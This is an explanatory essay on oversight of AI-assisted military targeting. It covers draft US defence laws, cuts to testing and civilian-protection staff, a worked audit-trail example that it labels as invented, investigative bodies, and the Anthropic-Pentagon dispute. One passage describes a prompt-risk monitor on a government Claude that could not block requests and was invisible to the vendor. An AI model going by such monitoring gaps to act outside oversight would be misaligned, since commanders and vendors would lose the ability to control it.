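Under the House Armed Services Committee's version, the Pentagon would have to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". An amendment quoted in the magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* names systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, including software for target development, so its wording would cover Maven.

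The Senate committee's draft emphasises records. Systems would have to store the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A related bill, S. 4682 (text on GovInfo), would also require records of what human operators did, in enough detail for a review after the attack. This matters because a log of the software alone would record what Maven recommended but not whether anyone opened the source image.

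None of the 2027 provisions had become law by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its bill, but only the Senate committee had approved the Senate's. A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

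### Cuts to operational testing

A developer's test might show that a model correctly labels 95 percent of a set of images. Operational testing measures whether the people who will use the tool make good decisions with it in realistic conditions. For a targeting system, testers could give an ordinary team a wartime deadline and 500 buildings whose uses the testers have confirmed, including 50 that closed or changed hands years ago. They would then count how many of the 50 reached the strike list.

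The Pentagon's testing office is called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports, though Congress decides the final amount. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of new equipment.

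Duplicate testing does waste time, but an independent office is useful because the program offices and armed services, which run their own tests, usually want the system to succeed. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for checking that AI systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The office would take this on with far fewer people and perhaps a third of the money.

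Test results for language models vary so widely that a general assurance of quality is of little use. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which advanced models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, models invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time. Newer models probably do better, but a command would still need test results for its own task, because a model that summarises documents well may be poor at recognising when there is no recent evidence about a site.

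### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

After the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon created the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program. Before an operation, its staff mapped where civilians lived and worked. They also helped update no-strike lists and studied the causes of mistakes. Most of the staff have since left, according to the news organisation ProPublica and to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), which draws on an unreleased Pentagon report.

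| Staff | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | about 200 | about 90% of the mission gone |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1, then "a handful" restored for the Iran campaign |

The first and last rows come from former personnel. ProPublica puts the center's original staff at roughly 30, perhaps because it didn't count contractors. Two current officials told Turse that the center still had nine people in July 2026, and that these staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The Pentagon cannot formally close the center without congressional approval.

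The Pentagon has given no detailed public reason for these cuts, and it didn't respond to ProPublica. Hegseth has made "lethality" his priority and treats many restrictions as obstacles to it. He dismissed the services' top military lawyers a month after taking office, and has called such lawyers "roadblocks". Critics of the civilian-harm program argue that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

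The law already requires precautions, but it doesn't provide staff to find out that a barracks has become a clinic. General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote during his confirmation that commanders saw "positive impacts from the program". Former staff say the full team would have started mapping Iran's civilian sites months before the war. They have an interest in defending their old jobs, and nobody can know whether they would have found the Minab school.

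### What a usable audit trail contains

An audit trail is a stored record that lets an outsider reconstruct how staff produced and approved a report or target. It has to include provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and what people or software have done to it since. It also has to include the questions, discarded answers and deleted words, which a folder of final documents leaves out.

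The table shows what such a record could contain for the former missile store that is now a furniture workshop. All the entries are invented.

| What the system stores | Entry for the building | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Function code from a 2020 image; truck images from this week | The only evidence of missiles is six years old |
| Model version and instructions | Exact model; "treat listed sites as active unless a source says otherwise" | A standing instruction favoured the old label |
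| Prompts | "Summarise the evidence that this site still stores missiles" | The analyst asked a leading question |
| Outputs | Three runs: "active missile store" twice, "use unknown since 2020" once | The model had produced a warning |
| Rejected options | Third run discarded; "warehouse or workshop" ranked second | Staff had another explanation available |
| Edits | Analyst deletes "last confirmed 2020" | The date disappeared before review |
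| Reviewer | Captain B. opened the summary and the truck images but not the 2020 report | The reviewer never saw the basis of the claim |
| Time spent | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The check was short |
| Approval | Colonel C. approved 60 targets together, each with a one-line description | The commander saw "missile store, active" |

An investigator who had only the final folder would probably blame old data. The full record points to several other causes, each with its own remedy. The staff could remove the standing instruction, train analysts to ask neutral questions, and stop the software from accepting a summary without a date.

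The investigator could also test which cause mattered most by rerunning the model with one change at a time. Suppose the model answers "active missile store" in 14 of 20 runs with the original question and standing instruction. The count falls to 12 with a neutral question, but to 3 without the standing instruction. The instruction would be the main cause, and it would have affected every other target the model summarised.

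The staff could then search the records for those targets. If 46 other folders relied on the same instruction and had no image newer than 2021, a commander could suspend them that afternoon, without waiting for anyone to finish a formal inquiry or decide who was at fault. During a war, this ability to act quickly is the strongest argument for keeping the records.

The record must also be hard to change after a mistake. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry's contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

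fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Here H is a formula that gives a completely different result if even one letter changes. If somebody later restores "last confirmed 2020" to hide the deletion, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one no longer match. The person could recalculate them all, so an office outside the command should hold a copy of each day's last fingerprint. This method exposes changes to a record but doesn't reveal what staff never entered, such as a telephone call or a question to a chatbot on another network.

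The time entry shows how long a file was open, but not whether the reviewer was reading it. If commanders began to reward long reviews, officers could leave files open while they did something else. A list of the sources they opened is harder to fake and gives an investigator more information.

### Central Command's two answers

On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

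That same month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets for the strikes. Two years later, Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed al-Rawi. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

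Both answers could be accurate. But if nobody recorded which software had nominated the car, investigators would find no indication of AI even if Maven had been involved. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says none examined the technology used to choose the target.

Even proof that Maven nominated the car wouldn't show that software caused al-Rawi's death. The car may have been the right target, and the mistake may have been failing to notice a man beside it. An audit trail would let investigators determine whether the mistake was choosing the car or missing the man.

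Supporters of Maven say it tags every piece of data, which seems hard to reconcile with Central Command's answer. The tags may not have existed in 2024, or staff may have deleted them. Perhaps more likely, the strike file and the software's log shared no identification number, so nobody could match them. That problem would be easy to fix. The spokesperson may also not have had access to the log.

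The same gap affects arguments about the war in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry say that Claude, used through Maven, generated the first day's targets, while Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of the targets struck in the first 96 hours. A field naming the software behind each target nomination would settle the disagreement, and would also have let Airwars compare strikes with and without AI in Somalia.

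### Labels and the missing database

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has taken one step towards better records. According to Airwars, the agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, acknowledged in 2025 that it used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Readers can tell from this label that no human produced what they are looking at.

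If only one agency labels machine-written text, the label doesn't help with text from others, and the report about the Chinese ship came from a different organisation. When an analyst pastes a labelled paragraph into a new document, the software should copy the label too.

Labels will become less informative as AI use spreads. Whitworth said the agency wanted to use AI "for everything, not just targeting", and readers soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every page. It would be more useful to say what the software did and what a person checked, for example: "AI identified the vehicles. An analyst confirmed them. Nobody has confirmed the building's current use." A reader who wanted more could follow a link to the audit trail.

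Turse reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center scrapped a database of civilian-harm records while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Investigators can use an audit trail to explain one strike, but they need records of many strikes in one place to find a pattern. If ten mistaken strikes in different countries all involved a database code more than five years old, ten separate investigators could each treat it as a local error.

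An AI assistant might help a staff of nine get through more reports. It would also need checking against past cases whose facts people had established, and those cases are harder to assemble without the database. The Senate committee's proposed repository would collect AI failures and near misses, so it would replace only part of what the center lost.

### The costs of keeping records

Secrecy is probably the biggest problem with keeping a log. A log is classified at the level of its most secret item, so one intercepted call could put the whole record out of reach of most investigators. The system could store the intercept separately and keep only its reference number, its date and a note on whether it supported the label in the main log. Prompts can be sensitive too, since they reveal what commanders are worried about. Someone would have to decide, ideally before an accident, which parts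 of the record each investigator could see.

A complete archive would also be very valuable to an enemy, who could learn from it which sites the military plans to attack and which disguises fool its detectors. The military could encrypt the records, keep them on separate networks and log everyone who opens them. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, and they would slow legitimate searches. The military already takes a smaller risk of the same kind by keeping target folders and source reports on its networks.

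Recording slows a review if the reviewer has to do it, but software can save prompts, outputs and opened files without taking any of the reviewer's time. If the text for one target took up a megabyte, the text for all 13,000 targets from the first 38 days in Iran would take up 13 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Images take up far more space, but the log only has to include their reference numbers, as long as the image archive keeps the images.

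Writing down reasons slows the checks. In the earlier example of twenty teams checking 1,000 targets in a day, each team had about 29 minutes per target, so a one-minute explanation would take about 3 percent of that time. At the reported hope of 1,000 targets an hour, the same teams would have 72 seconds per target, and the explanation would take more than four-fifths of it. If a launcher is about to reach a tunnel, the officer could say the reason aloud and complete the record afterwards. If there is no time to write one sentence about why a building is a target, the pace is probably also too fast to check the target.

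Records also change how people behave. An analyst who expects an investigator to read every question may stop asking naive but useful ones, or discuss doubts by telephone. Commanders could reduce this effect by promising not to punish honest errors that staff report themselves, as aviation safety programs often do. The promise would need an exception for recklessness, and staff would have to believe it.

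The model itself may be the hardest item to keep, because vendors retire old models and the Pentagon wants new ones within a month of release. Palantir says the Pentagon has already replaced Claude in its classified systems. Unless the Pentagon or Anthropic kept a working copy of the version that Maven used in February, along with its instructions and data, nobody can test how that version would have described the compound in Minab.

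## Who investigates and who answers for a wrong target

Good records help only if someone outside the unit that made the mistake can read them. In the United States, several kinds of institution or process could reveal the truth about a strike on the wrong building.

| Body or route | Access to secret material | Power to compel | Publishes? | Known work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command inquiry | Whatever the command can see | Can order troops to answer, within limits | If commanders choose | Unpublished Minab inquiry, which reportedly cites overreliance on AI |
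| Inspectors general | Nearly full, though the defense secretary can block some inquiries | Subpoenas | Usually, without the secrets | Contract checks; little on targeting |
| Analytic ombudsman | Intelligence reports and their sources | None | Rarely | None known |
| Congressional committees | Broad, but agencies often resist | Subpoenas, normally controlled by the majority | Often | Letters, hearings and draft laws |
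| Whistleblowers | Only what they already know | None | Not lawfully, if it is secret | None known through official channels |
| US courts | Can inspect secrets, but the government can claim privilege | Court orders | Yes | The Anthropic rulings |
| UN investigators | None | None | Yes | The Minab report |

Most of the investigative bodies with the best access depend on officials who may prefer to keep the results private. UN investigators can publish freely, but they have no access to secret material.

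### Command inquiries and inspectors general

After a suspected mistake, a commander normally appoints an officer to investigate. The officer can order troops to make statements, although they may refuse to incriminate themselves. A software company's engineers don't take orders from the officer, so an inquiry into a tool like Maven may depend on the company's cooperation.

A military's inquiry into its own strike can be serious. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command published a long, redacted report and disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges. But commands also have a reason to protect themselves. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told ProPublica that every command's first response is "No, we didn't kill civilians."

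Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments, with some legal independence from the people who run them. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena documents and witnesses. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry to protect sensitive operations or intelligence, but must notify Congress. The office can investigate thoroughly when it chooses to, as it did when it searched more than 17 million files after the 2015 complaint at Central Command. It has looked much less closely at AI. Its 2022 evaluation of Project Maven examined how the Pentagon monitored the contracts, not whether the software labelled buildings correctly.

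Overseas operations that last more than 60 days also get a lead inspector general, who coordinates oversight across several departments. According to the Department of War Inspector General's *Overseas Contingency Operations*, this official reports every quarter to the defense secretary, Congress and the public. The war against Iran passed 60 days at the end of April. Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general, became its lead inspector general on May 12, but his office did not announce this until June 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general leading comprehensive government-wide oversight of Iran war* (2026). On May 28, the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026), apparently unaware of the appointment, wrote to remind the official who had made it that the law required one.

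The first quarterly report was due in the autumn, according to USAID OIG's *Inspectors General Initiate Coordinated Oversight for Operation Epic Fury* (2026). These reports generally cover programs, funding and major developments, so they may contain little about one school. They can also be entirely secret. The Department of War Inspector General is reporting on an operation designated in January 2026 but cannot publicly identify it.

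The inspectors are less independent than they were. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Moring and his colleagues now know that a president can remove them illegally without a court giving them their jobs back, though this doesn't show that Moring will avoid a difficult subject.

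### The analytic ombudsman and whistleblowers

A 2004 law requires ODNI to have someone analysts can complain to about politicization or poor tradecraft. This official, the analytic ombudsman, can give advice, arbitrate and open inquiries, but cannot order an agency to withdraw a report.

The ombudsman's best-known inquiry examined intelligence on foreign interference in the 2020 election. Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2021 that he had found politicization in more than one direction. Analysts working on Russia complained that managers held back their work because it was unwelcome. Some analysts working on China were reluctant to have their findings used to support Trump's policies.

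Zulauf learned this because analysts told him. Analysts might have nothing to report if a language model's standing instructions kept unwelcome findings out of the first draft. An ombudsman would need to read those instructions without waiting for a complaint, and no public rule seems to provide for that. The ombudsman also works for the director of national intelligence, whose acting chief of staff demanded the rewrite of the assessment on Venezuela.

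An intelligence employee can lawfully tell Congress about a secret problem by taking an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious problem or a breach of the law, but not a difference of opinion about policy. An analyst who thinks a chatbot is biased towards alarming answers would therefore do best to bring test results.

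The procedure can fail at the last step. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress received it only after the dispute became public, and Trump fired the inspector general the following year.

Unnamed officials told reporters most of what the public knows about the Chinese ship and the Minab strike. The law doesn't protect those officials if they disclosed classified information.

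### What Congress asked in 2026

Congress has the strongest tools, because its committees can hear secret testimony, issue subpoenas and withhold money. But a subpoena normally needs the support of the committee's majority. In 2026 Republicans controlled both chambers, so the Democrats who made many of the requests for information would normally have needed Republican support to issue a subpoena.

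Within two weeks of the Minab strike, Hegseth was asked whether the military had relied on AI targeting, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). On July 13 lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, according to Stewart and Ali. The three senators who wrote about the Chinese ship asked for inspector general investigations. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November. Just Security's *Questions for Congress* (2026) was still proposing that month what lawmakers should ask about AI in targeting.

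The most relevant public hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), took place on September 16. Its witness list included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. The commission is a bipartisan House body that does not write defence law. Its hearing could explore the risks but was unlikely to establish who opened the file on the school.

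Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares provisions on responsibility in the draft defence laws for 2027. The Senate committee's version would require regulations that keep every use of force under a clear, accountable human chain of command. A separate bill by Senator Adam Schiff is more specific. It would require a designated commander to answer for each engagement "or class of engagements", and a class could include one strike or a thousand. The House version would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

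None of the Senate bills that Just Security examined provides for investigations after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm. This is a serious omission because the Senate committee's proposed collection of AI failures would be of limited use for targeting if nobody was assigned to find out whether AI was involved.

The same article called it "highly likely" that some safeguards would become law, but it was published before the House vote. On July 22 the House passed its bill 216 to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war, and Republicans had arranged to attach a contested voter identification law before sending the bill to the Senate. The AI provisions could therefore fail because of disputes unrelated to AI.

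### Courts and international bodies

American courts rarely hear claims from foreign victims of US strikes. In 1998 US missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which officials had linked to chemical weapons. Its owner sued, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the decision to attack a political question that judges could not review.

Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Vincennes' Aegis system. An appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The law bars claims against the government over combat activities in wartime, and the judges gave the companies similar protection.

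Lawsuits about other matters can still produce useful evidence about targeting. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer filed a sworn declaration in a case against xAI, the maker of the language model Grok. According to Just Security, the officer stated that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. The sworn statement is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, and its claim is narrower than the reports that Grok "generated" those targets.

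Iran took the Flight 655 case to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian dead, about $250,000 each, without admitting fault. Iran has no obvious way to bring a similar case over Minab. The Flight 655 case relied on aviation treaties, which don't cover a strike on a school, and on a friendship treaty that the United States has since left.

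The International Criminal Court prosecutes individuals, but neither Iran nor the United States is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for the war, though that would also expose its own officials to prosecution. The court has jurisdiction in Gaza because the Palestinians have joined. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, and the public summary of the allegations doesn't mention AI.

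### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed if a fully autonomous weapon committed a war crime. In his view, the programmers could not have predicted what it would do, the commander could not have controlled it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. People now make similar arguments about decision-support systems, even though a person approves each strike.

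Suppose a missile hits the furniture workshop. The analyst cut the date from the summary, the reviewer and the colonel hurried, and the software company designed a screen that didn't show how old the evidence was. The government had sent away the staff who might have noticed the workshop. Each of them contributed, and each can blame somebody else. An article in Foreign Policy In Focus describes the same problem at Minab, where the company can say it only supplies the platform, and the operator can say the data arrived already ranked.

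The colonel had to take all feasible precautions and could not hand that duty to software. In that sense, the usual answer that the commander is always responsible is correct. But a court may not be able to convict the colonel of a crime. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If the analyst and reviewer made honest mistakes, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent.

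Crootof thinks wilfulness is the right standard for criminal guilt but that it leaves a loophole for accidents. If nobody acted wilfully, nobody is guilty of a war crime, and neither international nor domestic law gives the victims a remedy. Lawyers disagree about whether "wilfully" includes recklessness, so what the commanders knew about the warnings before the Minab strike matters a great deal.

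In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can help prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failures at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeteers at least accepted the risk. That conclusion went further than the evidence available in March, because someone who never looked at a recent image may have been careless without being aware of any risk. The later reports of bypassed warnings are better evidence for it.

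Bo's point about software is more persuasive. Military planners choose which data such a platform uses, and the platform can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that setting it up badly could itself breach the duty to take precautions. On this view, AI gives investigators more human decisions to examine, such as setting the age limit for images or turning off a warning, and who made them. Investigators can examine these decisions only if the system recorded them.

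A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, so it can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. If the military failed to take feasible precautions, the state broke the law, whether the main fault lay with the analyst or the colonel. But it is difficult to find a court that can hear the claim.

Short of a criminal conviction, a military can reprimand people, remove them from their posts or change its procedures. The Pentagon punished nobody after the 2021 Kabul strike, so much of the problem that people attribute to AI is older than AI. Software makes the problem worse by adding another party to blame and making the cause harder to trace, but it doesn't remove the commander's duty or the state's obligation.

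### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A vendor can try to stop dangerous uses of its own model. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then agreed to give up most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such uses.

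At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised these concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he might label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to work for the Pentagon because it was essential. These two threats seem to contradict each other.

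Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Within hours, US forces attacked Iran using Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The administration had allowed six months to phase Claude out, partly because companies such as Palantir had built it into their systems.

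The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the label in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief. A judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended one designation in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. The court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and broken the law on supply-chain risks. The government justified its decision only with a four-page memo and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

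The company did less well in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the court gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over its AI supply "during an active military conflict" than to one company's financial losses. The judges also seemed doubtful at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That case was still open when the California court ruled.

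In practice, the Pentagon got much of what it wanted. It could still choose vendors that accept its "any lawful use" condition, and it has reportedly replaced Claude. If the California ruling survives, the government cannot blacklist a vendor for criticising it, but a vendor that insists on limits on use can still lose the contract.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the Minab strike, because the school was not in the United States and a person approved the attack.

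### What a vendor can know

Even a limit that covered targeting would have been hard for Anthropic to enforce. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract. The company couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version of Claude included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

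If an officer had asked Claude about the compound in Minab, Anthropic would not have known. The risk scores might help an investigator if the government kept them, but a question about a "naval facility" would probably have looked routine.

A vendor that doesn't know the targets can't reasonably answer for each one, but it can answer for how often the model makes mistakes, which tasks nobody has tested and what changed in the latest version. Palantir has more to answer for than a model supplier because it helps design what officers see. For example, if Maven displays a label without the date of its evidence, Palantir can fix that without knowing the targets.

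Crootof argues that private companies are too weak a check to rely on. They normally have an incentive to overstate what their products can do, and the law shields them from liability for defects. She therefore takes it seriously when a contractor warns that its own product isn't ready. Hegseth's objection to a corporate veto is also reasonable, since voters can't remove the head of a software company. The Pentagon could satisfy both concerns by keeping the final decision but requiring vendors to disclose their test results and known failures. A vendor that hid a serious fault should lose its protection from liability.

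### Oversight in Britain and Canada

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who oversees how the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and other public bodies use surveillance powers. Judges in the commissioner's office must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, except in emergencies. The office's inspectors can examine secret records, and officials must give them the information they need. The commissioner reports to the prime minister every year, and Parliament receives a version without the most sensitive material. A panel of technical experts advises on new technology.

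This is stronger advance control than anything the United States has for AI targeting, but it applies to a different activity. If an intercepted call led to a strike on the furniture workshop, the commissioner could ask whether the interception was lawful, but generally not whether the military should have bombed the building.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, has a broader mandate, which covers national security and intelligence activities in every federal department, including National Defence. According to NSIRA, it checks whether these activities are "lawful, reasonable and necessary", hears complaints from the public and reports to Parliament. A similar body in the United States could trace a false claim from the CIA to Central Command. Those organisations now have separate inspectors general, who would have to cooperate to do this.

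In October 2025 the Canadian agency opened a review of how the security services define, use and govern AI. In *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Deschamps (2025) told ministers that reviewers could see classified and legally privileged information, but not Cabinet secrets. The reviewers might also ask for access to systems and carry out their own technical inspections, which few American overseers seem to have done with military AI.

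No findings appear to be public yet. Known Canadian uses of AI include translating documents and detecting malicious software, according to CJME, so the review may not reveal much about targeting. The agency makes recommendations rather than orders, although it tracks whether departments carry them out.

### Proposals for a pause, an audit and compensation

Brian Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, use of the AI system involved would automatically stop in comparable missions. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and approvals, and the Pentagon would have to explain the system's role in public. He borrows the idea from software companies, which sometimes stop releasing new features when a service has failed too often. He adds that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending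 military AI when its reliability is in doubt.

The main difficulty is deciding what to suspend. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so suspending it would have disrupted nearly the whole campaign. US forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days, so a two-week pause could have delayed almost 4,800 strikes. Suspending Maven might not have made the remaining strikes safer either, because officers would have used the same outdated database with less help finding newer images.

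A narrower pause would suspend only the targets that share the suspected fault. After Minab, that could have meant every building labelled as military on old evidence, with no recent image to support the label. If this described one target in twenty, a two-week pause would have delayed about 240 strikes instead of 4,800. Staff could have released each target as soon as they had checked it. The military would need records good enough to find those targets quickly, and a wider pause would make sense if it didn't have them.

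The rule should also let a confidential damage assessment start a pause, without waiting for a public admission. ProPublica reports that Bellingcat authenticated the video of the missile on March 8, eight days after the strike, while some officials reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. This trigger would give commanders a new reason to avoid making damage assessments. An enemy could also invent civilian deaths to slow attacks, so an accusation alone should not be enough to start a pause.

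Some military experts object to any rule that slows operations. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that procedures designed for fighting insurgents are unlikely to suit a war with China, which would be far faster and larger. His argument is reasonable for moving launchers and ships but much weaker for buildings. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told the magazine that restrictions will be hard to loosen in time as the tools improve. An automatic end date would help if the Pentagon had to publish test results before the restriction expired.

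The independent review could be modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes to find their causes and leaves punishment and damages to other bodies. A military equivalent would need security clearances, technical staff, a saved copy of the AI model and a deadline for publishing what it could. Officers might be more candid with investigators who couldn't punish them. But such a board could become a way to avoid holding anyone responsible, so prosecutors would need to remain free to gather their own evidence. The board would have the same weakness as the inspectors general if the president could dismiss its members at will.

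Crootof proposes a way to compensate civilians for accidents without first proving a crime. She hopes this would recognise the victims' losses and give militaries a reason to take more care. Payments would have to be much larger than in the past to create that incentive. After the Kunduz attack, the United States offered $6,000 to each family of the dead, according to ProPublica. At that rate, payments for the 157 people whom Airwars named at Minab would total $942,000, from a defence budget of more than $1 trillion. The investigation needed before each payment would probably do more to prevent the next mistake than the payment.
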